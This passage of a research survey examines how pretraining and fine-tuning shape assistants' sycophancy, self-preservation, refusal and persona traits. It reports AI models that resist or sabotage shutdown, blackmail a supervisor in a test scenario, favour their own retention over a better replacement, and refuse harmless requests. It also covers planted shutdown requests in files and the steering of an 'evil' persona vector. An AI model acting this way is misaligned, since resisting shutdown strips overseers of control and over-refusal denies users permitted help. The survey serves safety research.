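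Qwen2.5 Instruct shows that how often a fine-tuned assistant gives in to users can also depend on its confidence. When a user replied with a wrong answer, it abandoned nearly all of its low-confidence answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones. It abandoned those most confident answers less often than its base model did. The OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 assistants abandoned nearly all of their most confident answers. All of these assistants had been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the difference.

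Yao and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would keep an answer it is confident in when a user objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source over a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when it is unsure. None of their 13 checkpoints did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one. They couldn't identify which parts of a training recipe produce which behavior. The Tülu and OLMo recipes are the best ones for studying this because their data and checkpoints are public and researchers can change one part at a time.

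## Where does talk of self-preservation come from?

Some AI assistants say that they would rather not be shut down, and some have sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task. It is less clear where these tendencies come from than where sycophancy comes from, because hardly anyone has measured them at successive checkpoints of one model. Most studies compare finished models from different companies. The evidence so far suggests that models learn in pretraining how people and fictional AIs talk about dying or being shut down, and that fine-tuning largely determines whether the Assistant talks that way. A model's behavior in shutdown tests depends so much on the instructions that it reveals little about the effects of either stage.

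### Saying, choosing and acting

Researchers use the term "self-preservation" for three behaviors, and a model can show one without the others. It can say that it would rather keep running. It can choose the self-preserving answer in a questionnaire, such as Tice and colleagues' questions about AI scenarios. It can also act to avoid shutdown while working as an agent that runs commands on a computer.

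Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, trained GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, but they never saw it subvert a task. By contrast, when Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, interrupted agents with shutdown requests, some agents continued their tasks without refusing or asking for more time. This accounted for 77% of the non-compliant responses in tests where the agents couldn't check who had sent the request.

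Fine-tuning can also change one of these without changing the others. For example, training an assistant to reply that it has no wish to survive changes what it says but may not change anything else.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that models can favour the option labelled A or B whatever its content. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) therefore put each question to a small Qwen model with the options in both orders, then altered the model's activations to push it towards accepting shutdown. This changed the model's answer in only four of 136 shutdown scenarios, and each time with only one of the two orders.

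### The 2022 questionnaire

The best-known early evidence comes from Perez and colleagues. According to Davaripour's summary, they found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and that more RLHF made models more likely to prefer avoiding shutdown. The second finding comes from comparing different amounts of RLHF rather than different companies' models, so it is evidence about the effect of that training stage.

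However, the trend doesn't show that RLHF created the preference. If the rate rose from 50% to 70%, for example, the model would already have chosen to avoid shutdown half the time before any RLHF. RLHF may also have raised the score partly by teaching a model with no default character to answer consistently as a single character who, like most characters, prefers to go on living.

No one appears to have repeated the test on the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 or Tülu 3. Doing so would separate the effects of SFT, preference optimization and RLVR. The 2022 trend is a poor guide to current models because many developers now train their assistants to deny having a preference for self-preservation.

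### What models borrow from fiction and from people

The most vivid evidence that talk of self-preservation comes from pretraining is a test by Marks and colleagues. The question to Claude Opus 4 was only what made it different from other AI assistants, but the model was also given a half-sentence about its secret goal, which it completed with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that the goal would stay hidden as long as it avoided related topics, and gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

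Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's fine-tuning rewarded this particular goal, and conclude that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining data. They add that assistants early in fine-tuning sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

This is good evidence of where the content came from but weak evidence of a disposition, because the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal and the model only had to name one. A wish to make paperclips is also different from a wish to survive, although the same reasoning applies to both. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, as a bad role model for AI. They add that few fictional AIs are comfortable with being turned off, so a model that fills gaps in the Assistant's character from its pretraining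 data will find few examples of an AI that accepts shutdown calmly.

Human writing is another likely source, since most people want to stay alive. Chua and colleagues tested this by training a separate model to claim that it was a conscious human. It behaved somewhat differently from the model that claimed to be a conscious AI, so imitation of people is probably not the whole explanation.

### Shutdown tests on released models

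Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran the best-known shutdown test. Schlatter and colleagues carried out more than 100,000 trials on 13 models there, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). As Thorstad describes the test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the model solves a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warns that the next use of the command will shut the model down. The model counts as resisting if it still answers later problems.

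OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions didn't tell them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other one.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. This conflicts with Thorstad's figures, probably because the instruction was in a different place. Palisade tested it both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and Thorstad's figures are for the user's message.

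The gap between OpenAI's models and Grok 4 could come from pretraining or fine-tuning, since the companies' models differ in both. The test may also be measuring something other than self-preservation, because the model has to choose between two instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this explanation by changing the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 trials per version.

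| What the instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

The measure counted any action other than immediately running the command as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit answers early. In the version with 84% compliance, the model's reasoning before every failure mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of the failures, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The third and fourth versions of the instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, with 500 trials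 each.

If fear of replacement were driving the resistance, the threat of being wiped should have increased it. A commenter on the study objects that a model is already reasoning dangerously if it works out that staying on will help it finish a task, even when a clear instruction overrides that reasoning. This is a fair point about risk, but a strong tendency to finish tasks would be enough to produce such reasoning without any attachment to survival, and much of fine-tuning rewards finishing tasks.

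Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and that most of the lasting resistance came from one model.

Biyani and colleagues removed some of the ambiguity by letting agents check a digital signature on each shutdown request. They interrupted seven recent models at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks, using six kinds of request, for 63,000 tests in all. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers and 3.6% on command-line tasks. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, including runs without the signature check. In the last column, the request was hidden in a file or query result that the agent read, so the correct response was to ignore it.

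| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

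Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't verify, but none that it could. It also ignored all but one of the planted requests, so it seems cautious about whose orders it follows. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone who asked. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from whose instructions they trust, which developers address in fine-tuning.

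When agents failed to stop on the command-line tasks, they most often said that the request looked suspicious (39%) or that the task came first (22%). None of the main categories of reasons was a wish to keep existing. These are only the reasons the agents stated, and about a quarter of the responses gave none.

xAI's models went from the most resistant in Palisade's test to among the most compliant in this one. The tests differ, and xAI may have changed the base model as well as the fine-tuning, so the improvement can't be credited to either stage.

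### A test that swaps the model's role

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, suspected that fine-tuned models had learned to deny self-preservation, so they looked for inconsistent choices instead. Their benchmark gives the model scores for a deployed AI system and a candidate replacement, which is better by up to five percentage points on average. The model decides whether to upgrade, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which it recommends keeping the deployed system when it is in that role but replacing it when it is in the candidate's role.

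A model that chose at random would score 25%, but it would also vote against its own side in both roles just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare, so random choice can't explain the high scores.

The rates for 23 released models ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 models exceeded 40%. Rates also varied widely within a single model depending on its reasoning setting. Qwen3-8B scored 41.6% when it reasoned before answering and 85.6% with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8%, 54.8% and 37.9% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

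Switching reasoning on or off in Qwen3-8B, with no further training, produced a 44-point gap in scores. This complicates what would otherwise be the study's best evidence for fine-tuning, the 43-point gap between Qwen3-30B-Instruct (76.6%) and Qwen3-30B-Thinking (33.2%). Both models come from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference. But the difference may reflect only that the Thinking model reasons before answering.

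The bias may also have little to do with survival. The prompt assigns the model a side, and a model that argues for whichever side it is on gets a high score. The bias was greatest when the candidate was less than two points better, when either side has a plausible case. It weakened when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model and strengthened when the prompt described a competition. Either an attachment to survival or a habit of playing the assigned part could produce these patterns.

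### Teaching self-preservation with small datasets

Experiments that add SFT to a finished assistant show more directly what fine-tuning can do. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on only 600 short questions and answers, in which the model said it was conscious and had feelings while still identifying as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences the training data didn't mention. Some of the strongest shifts were in preferences about shutdown, deletion of the model's parameters and changes to its persona.

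A further comparison suggests that the examples brought out an association the model already had. When the team told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences shifted much further in the same directions. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so GPT-4.1 must already have associated being conscious with wanting to survive. Pretraining is the likelier source of this association, since OpenAI's assistant denies being conscious. This fits the persona selection model.

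The same 600 examples had weaker effects on Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the starting model matters too. But all three models had already been fine-tuned as assistants, so the difference could come from their pretraining or from that earlier fine-tuning.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained the trait directly. They wanted Qwen3.5-4B to argue against its own shutdown, and compared three versions of the training replies. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version, then rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. Asked whether it is alive, for example, the model in the rewritten version says that it isn't alive biologically but that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The third version still recommended keeping the system, but without the model's personal stake in the matter.

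The tests put the trained models in 36 simulated situations, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. The version with explicit first-person reasons showed the strongest self-preservation. In one case, the model was running a university help desk during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note. It kept recommending that the university leave it available, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up, but it didn't refuse the work or deceive anyone.

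Fine-tuning data can make a model resist shutdown without mentioning shutdown. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for datasets of about 150 examples that read like ordinary fine-tuning data but induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets identified a behaviour they induced 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A rise in self-preservation between two versions of an assistant could therefore come from fine-tuning data that looks irrelevant. The results don't show how often developers create such data by accident, because the team searched for it.

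### How developers permit or suppress talk of feelings

A model that talks about fearing death or replacement usually describes itself as having other feelings too. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, observe that developers generally train assistants not to claim feelings or preferences. The researchers trained five small models to claim them, using reinforcement learning on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" and "Do you want to continue existing?" The original version of each model scored the replies, giving more reward to more human-like ones.

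The method worked on all five models. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model already gives sometimes, so earlier fine-tuning had probably made this kind of talk rare without removing it. However, the human-like models answered questions less truthfully than copies the team had trained to sound more like machines.

Anthropic allows more of this talk. Claude Opus 4.6 says that it may be conscious, which Chua and colleagues attribute to the constitution used in its training. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reports that Anthropic also pledges in the constitution not to suppress any feelings Claude may have. It also reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed sadness about conversations ending but generally stayed calm when threatened with termination, so even these two reactions can differ within one model. Without extra training, the older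 Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 scored about the same on several preferences as the GPT-4.1 that Chua and colleagues had trained to claim consciousness. OpenAI and Anthropic have different policies and their assistants talk differently, as one would expect if fine-tuning controls such talk, but their base models also differ.

Marks and colleagues list four policies a developer could adopt for how the assistant talks about emotions. The developer could train it to deny having them, to express whichever ones users like best, or to give a stock reply that the matter is unclear, or could interfere as little as possible. They warn that training it to deny emotions could backfire, because a model might infer that the Assistant has feelings and is lying about them. They base this prediction on the persona selection model and offer no experiment that tests it.

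If developers interfere as little as possible with how a model expresses feelings, Marks and colleagues expect it to imitate expressions in its pretraining data, especially those written by earlier assistants. These expressions therefore wouldn't reveal what the model "really" feels. Even in a new base model, talk of feelings could come from another company's fine-tuning several years earlier.

### Evidence that separates the stages

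The argument that models borrow talk of self-preservation from fiction, Palisade's results, and the comparisons between companies' models are all based on released models. Apart from the 2022 RLHF trend, two Google DeepMind studies of Gemini, published in June 2026, come closest to providing evidence from each stage of training.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. The two sets behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at coding, so later stages such as reinforcement learning added little to these behaviours. The tests didn't measure self-preservation specifically, and since all the models had both pretraining and SFT, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

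Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* does separate them, using a blackmail scenario. In the original version, a model working for a fictional company reads emails revealing that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Leading models blackmailed the supervisor in 79% to 96% of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*.

The DeepMind team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which models wrote the replies. The tendency to blackmail persisted with replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with Olmo 3's original replies, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The replies therefore caused the difference.

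For about 5% of the prompts, a reply involved role-play. Using Gemini's replies for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and the reverse removed it. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect. The team concludes that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that the new model learned this tendency from Gemini's replies. If so, a high blackmail rate may reflect a model's readiness to act out a dramatic scenario more than any wish to survive.

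Expressions of distress followed a different pattern. The team repeatedly told each model that it was wrong and rated the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash showed less distress after training on Olmo's prompts than after its usual SFT, but which model had written the training replies made little difference. When both base models were trained on the same Olmo data, Gemini still expressed significantly more distress than Olmo. This points to a difference between the base models, which could be in their size and architecture as well as their pretraining data.

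Distress at being corrected differs from fear of shutdown, and no comparable experiment has tested where an assistant's stated wish to keep running comes from. Olmo would be a good model to test first. Migliarini and colleagues measured a self-preservation rate of 57% in the finished Olmo 3.1 Instruct, and the Allen Institute's open releases would let researchers run the same test on the earlier stages.

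## Which parts of refusal does safety training add?

When an assistant refuses to write a blackmail letter, it distinguishes the request from a harmless one, declines instead of complying, and words the refusal in a particular way, perhaps with an apology or a moral judgement. It also has to decide which requests to refuse when harmful and harmless ones look similar, such as questions about blowing up a house and blowing up a balloon.

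Models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones before safety training, the part of fine-tuning meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, but how many depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Safety training makes refusal reliable and strongly influences which requests a model refuses and how it words its refusals.

### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

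Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they extracted the direction that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones and found that it strongly affected whether the model refused. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests too, including one that declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

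To test whether fine-tuning had created this direction, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four of the chat models and their base models. The base models' activations also lined up with the chat model's direction on harmful instructions, and much less so on harmless ones. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning leads the model to use it for refusal.

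This evidence doesn't fully justify the name "refusal direction". The direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may partly represent harmfulness. Newer work finds that harmfulness and refusal have separable directions. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *HARC* (2026) finds that they diverge in some layers in five model families. A base model whose activations line up with the chat model's refusal direction may therefore be representing harmfulness without any tendency to refuse.

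### Base models decline some requests

Some base models do refuse, though. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% on average, and the chat models made from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

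In other studies, base models' refusal rates range from almost zero to about half. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in an OLMo base model on 60 harmful prompts. These studies used different prompts, which can strongly affect how often base models refuse. A comment on the post by Kissane and colleagues reports that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the text was labelled only "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when an added sentence described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite.

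The persona selection model would predict something like this, because a polite assistant in a story is more likely to refuse to help with a crime than a villain's henchman. But Pythia often wrote nonsense, and the comment doesn't report how often it refused harmless requests under the longer prompt, so much of the 100% refusal rate could come from refusing everything.

Yu and colleagues also found that nearly all refusals in each of their three base models depended on a group of neurons that made up less than 1% of those they searched. Random groups of the same size mattered much less. When they repeated the search on a single checkpoint, the groups they found overlapped by only 26% on average, so a model seems to have several partly redundant ways to produce a refusal.

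### Why the base model's direction transfers poorly

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Arditi and colleagues. They extracted separate refusal directions from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, a version fine-tuned on Tülu 3's SFT data, and Meta's Instruct version. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then added each direction to a model's activations while it answered harmless requests.

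| Model answering | Refusals, nothing added | Base direction added | SFT direction added | Instruct direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | not reported | not reported |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | not reported |
| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on Instruct, although it worked fairly well on the SFT model. Du and colleagues also found that each model's refusals of harmful requests hardly depended on the base direction. This was true even of the base model's own refusals, so the direction may be a poor measure of refusal in the model it came from.

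Fine-tuning doesn't change everything this much. The same study also extracted a direction for whether a statement is true. A classifier built from the base model's direction was about as accurate on the fine-tuned models as one built from their own, differing by less than four percentage points.

The two refusal results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Arditi and colleagues checked whether the base model's activations vary along the chat model's direction. Du and colleagues checked whether the base model's direction changes the chat model's behaviour. The results could both hold in a simplified case where activations have just two parts, one that tracks harmful subject matter and one that leads to declining.

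| Average difference between harmful and harmless prompts | Harmful subject | Leads to declining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 1 |
| Chat model | 1 | 5 |

The cosine similarity between these two directions is low, at (5×1 + 1×5)/26, or 0.38. Yet the base model's harmful prompts score about 2 units higher than its harmless ones along the chat model's direction, so the base model appears to have that direction already. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model moves the part that leads to declining by only 1 unit, while adding the chat model's own direction moves it by 5.

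In this example, the chat model's direction should also work well in the base model. Kissane and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where adding the chat model's direction raised the base model's refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Du and colleagues found that directions from base models transferred poorly to chat models in the same two families. This asymmetry fits the explanation that pretraining supplies the recognition of harm and a weak link from it to declining, and fine-tuning strengthens that link, but neither paper tests this directly. The oldest model Kissane and colleagues tested, LLaMA 1 7B, fits less well because directions transferred poorly between it and its chat version.

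### What makes declining reliable

Fine-tuning has its clearest effect on blatantly harmful requests. In tests by Du and colleagues, the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of them, while the Tülu 3 SFT version refused 99% and Meta's Instruct version refused 98%. Although the two fine-tuning recipes are quite different, the choice between them barely affects how often the model refuses these requests.

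SFT alone is enough to reach such rates, but later training can still strengthen refusal. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, the OLMo model refused nearly all of the selected prompts after SFT. Its refusal direction already pointed much the same way as the finished model's, but affected behaviour considerably less than it did after DPO. Models with refusal rates near 100% can therefore differ in how firmly they refuse. The experiment by Lu and colleagues also revealed a difference despite similar refusal rates after SFT.

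Ordinary instruction training adds much less refusal. Yu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that sound similar. The model complied with 66% of the unsafe questions, about the same as the base models Llama-3-8B (65%) and Qwen2.5-7B (62%). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Mistral base model complied with about 42% and the Instruct version with about 40%. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) similarly found that Mixtral 8x7B and OLMo 7B refused least and Llama 8B most. It attributes the gap to the developers' safety tuning, since the number of parameters made no difference.

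Some developers deliberately train models to stop refusing. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes "helpful-only" models, which researchers train to comply with every request so they can measure dangerous capabilities. So refusal is not hard to change, and even fine-tuning for other purposes can weaken it.

The starting model still affects the result. Yu and colleagues gave three models the same safety training, then measured compliance with XSTest's unsafe questions.

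| Starting model | Before | After safety SFT | After safety DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 31% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 66% | 40% | 27% |

The SFT and DPO columns come from separate runs on different datasets. All three models began with nearly the same compliance rate, but DPO almost eliminated compliance in Qwen and left Llama complying about half the time. Pretraining may explain some of this difference, but the Mistral model had also gone through its developer's fine-tuning.

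### Where the line falls

A model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too. In the same experiment, safety SFT raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions from 1% to 19%, and Qwen's from 5% to 28%. DPO raised Qwen's rate to 35% but Llama's only to 3%.

The form of the training replies matters a lot. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the replies to the harmful requests between versions. A typical reply in such datasets opens with a stock refusal and then gives reasons. Other versions kept only the stock refusal or only the reasons, and one gave reasons that named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of "such a request".

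| Safety replies in training | Llama-3.1-8B, safe questions answered | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B-v0.3, safe questions answered | Mistral-7B-v0.3, harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons naming the act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

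The table is a small grid comparing fine-tuning recipes across two base models, with safe questions from XSTest and harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct. The average share of safe questions answered rises from 44% in the first row to about 82% in the last, while the two base models differ by only about 6 points on average. Within this grid, the recipe affects which questions a model refuses far more than the base model does.

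Kim and Kim think models learn to associate a stock opening with surface features of the request, such as the words "blow up". The Llama model trained on stock refusals with reasons wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone explained it but still declined to help blow up a house. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the reply raised Llama's rate from 39% to 60%, which supports their view. The improvement comes with slightly more compliance with harmful requests, as the last two rows show.

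Wrongful refusals have fallen sharply across Llama models in a few years. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to do ordinary classification tasks while taking on personas. When judging whether text was offensive, Llama-2-13B wrongly refused 87% of the time and Llama-3-8B 23%, while later Llama 3 versions almost never did. Meta changed both the base model and the fine-tuning between generations, but the results from Kim and Kim make fine-tuning a likely cause of the drop.

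Models also differ in what triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two of them and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A model can also recognize a sensitive subject without refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) finds that, for political subjects, detecting the subject and deciding how to respond are separate processes, and that the learned connection between them varies across developers. One model may refuse while another gives a slanted answer, which a test that counts refusals would score as compliance.

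### Comparing companies

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families. The rate of full or partial compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning. For commercial products, it's unclear how much of the refusal rate comes from the model itself.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three ways a request can fail: a filter on the input, the model's own written refusal and a filter on the output. On one set of difficult harmless prompts, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Adding the two rates would mostly measure the filter, which is separate software, rather than the model's disposition.

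The same problem affects *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on biological research prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other companies' services. This estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from 6 to 78), and it includes the effect of any filters.

Even with the filters set aside, recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in what they refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* started from 7,664 prompts, and each of six models clearly refused between 790 and 1,990 of them. Only 1,750 of the prompts were harmful or controversial, so the model that refused the most must have refused at least 240 benign ones. The older tests no longer reveal these unnecessary refusals. The six models refused under 3% of XSTest prompts, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject,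 a newer set of harmless requests designed to look harmful.

### Wording and tone

Refusals differ in their reasons as well as their phrasing. A model may decline because a request is harmful, because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because the question is incomplete. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the kind of refusal it gave. They also found a core set of finer-grained internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to each style or subject.

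Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar structure using 213 matched sets of prompts. Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety had a large direction in common, and the features specific to each appeared mainly in later layers. On their account, the model first determines that it will refuse and then determines why. Both studies looked only at fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the shared part comes from pretraining.

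The wording of refusals is easier to trace to a stage of training. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to 0–4%. Apologetic refusals can't have disappeared from the web in two years, so a change in fine-tuning is by far the more likely explanation. Models also differ in the reasons they give. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its.

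Models from the same developer often sound alike, but the developer is only a rough guide to how a model refuses. Llama 3.1's 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions differed by an average of only 2.4 points across the style features Li and colleagues measured, but Qwen3-8B apologized in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which tested 60 models, found that habits such as warning the user or offering an alternative differed consistently by company. Mannerisms specific to refusals differed consistently only when the researchers pooled several scenes.

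### Do older chatbots teach newer base models to refuse?

Chatbot refusals have been accumulating on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A newer base model could learn from them to refuse requests, so its refusals may come indirectly from another company's safety training.

Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because its training data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so training on chatbot text can't be necessary for refusal. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the newer Gemma and Qwen base models often read like a chat model's. When the researchers added LLaMA 1's own refusal direction, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which they call "incompetent refusal".

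A commenter on the post suggests that these replies come from human writing, since people on the web often say they can't help because they don't know how. If so, safety refusals might develop from ordinary admissions of ignorance. Son and colleagues' results give this idea only limited support. In their fine-tuned models, a classifier trained on safety refusals recognized refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%.

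The chat-like style of newer base models has other possible causes. Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text from earlier Qwen models, and commenters suspect the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which may have left fewer examples of anyone complying with a harmful request. The OLMo base model is also newer than ChatGPT but hardly refused, so being newer isn't enough to make a base model refuse.

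Refusals that developers deliberately add to pretraining data can affect a model's behavior. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which an assistant declines. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) pretrained two models with added reflections on safety and tested them before any fine-tuning. Harmful prompts succeeded against these models 2.9% and 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model. The same paper found that SafeLM, the model from the *Safety Pretraining* project, refused some harmless requests, including one for a diaper advertisement.

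These developers chose the text and how much of it to use, so their results don't show that an ordinary web crawl contains enough refusals to have an effect. Researchers could test this by pretraining one model on a crawl and another on the same crawl with the chatbot conversations removed, then comparing how often each base model refuses and in what words. Until then, the evidence that web crawls accidentally teach refusal is mostly the difference in style between LLaMA 1 and its successors, which could also arise because the successors were better models trained on differently filtered data.

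## Are personality traits created by fine-tuning or selected from pretraining?

Models form internal representations of traits such as patience, humor and cruelty very early in pretraining, and these representations can still influence the model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strongly affects how much of a trait the assistant shows, and a few thousand examples can make a polite assistant malicious.

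### How to compute a persona vector

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors for finished assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models, which don't reliably follow instructions.

1. Write two contrasting descriptions of a character called Alex. In one he wants to cause suffering, and in the other he has a strong sense of ethics.
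2. After each description, add the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and have the model continue the text. Repeat this with 20 situations and five pairs of descriptions.
3. Have another language model score each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it expresses the intended character. Discard any that score too low on either.
4. Average the model's activations at one layer over the evil continuations and over the harmless ones, then subtract.

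The result is the persona vector:

v = average activation (evil) − average activation (harmless)

To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h at the same layer while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

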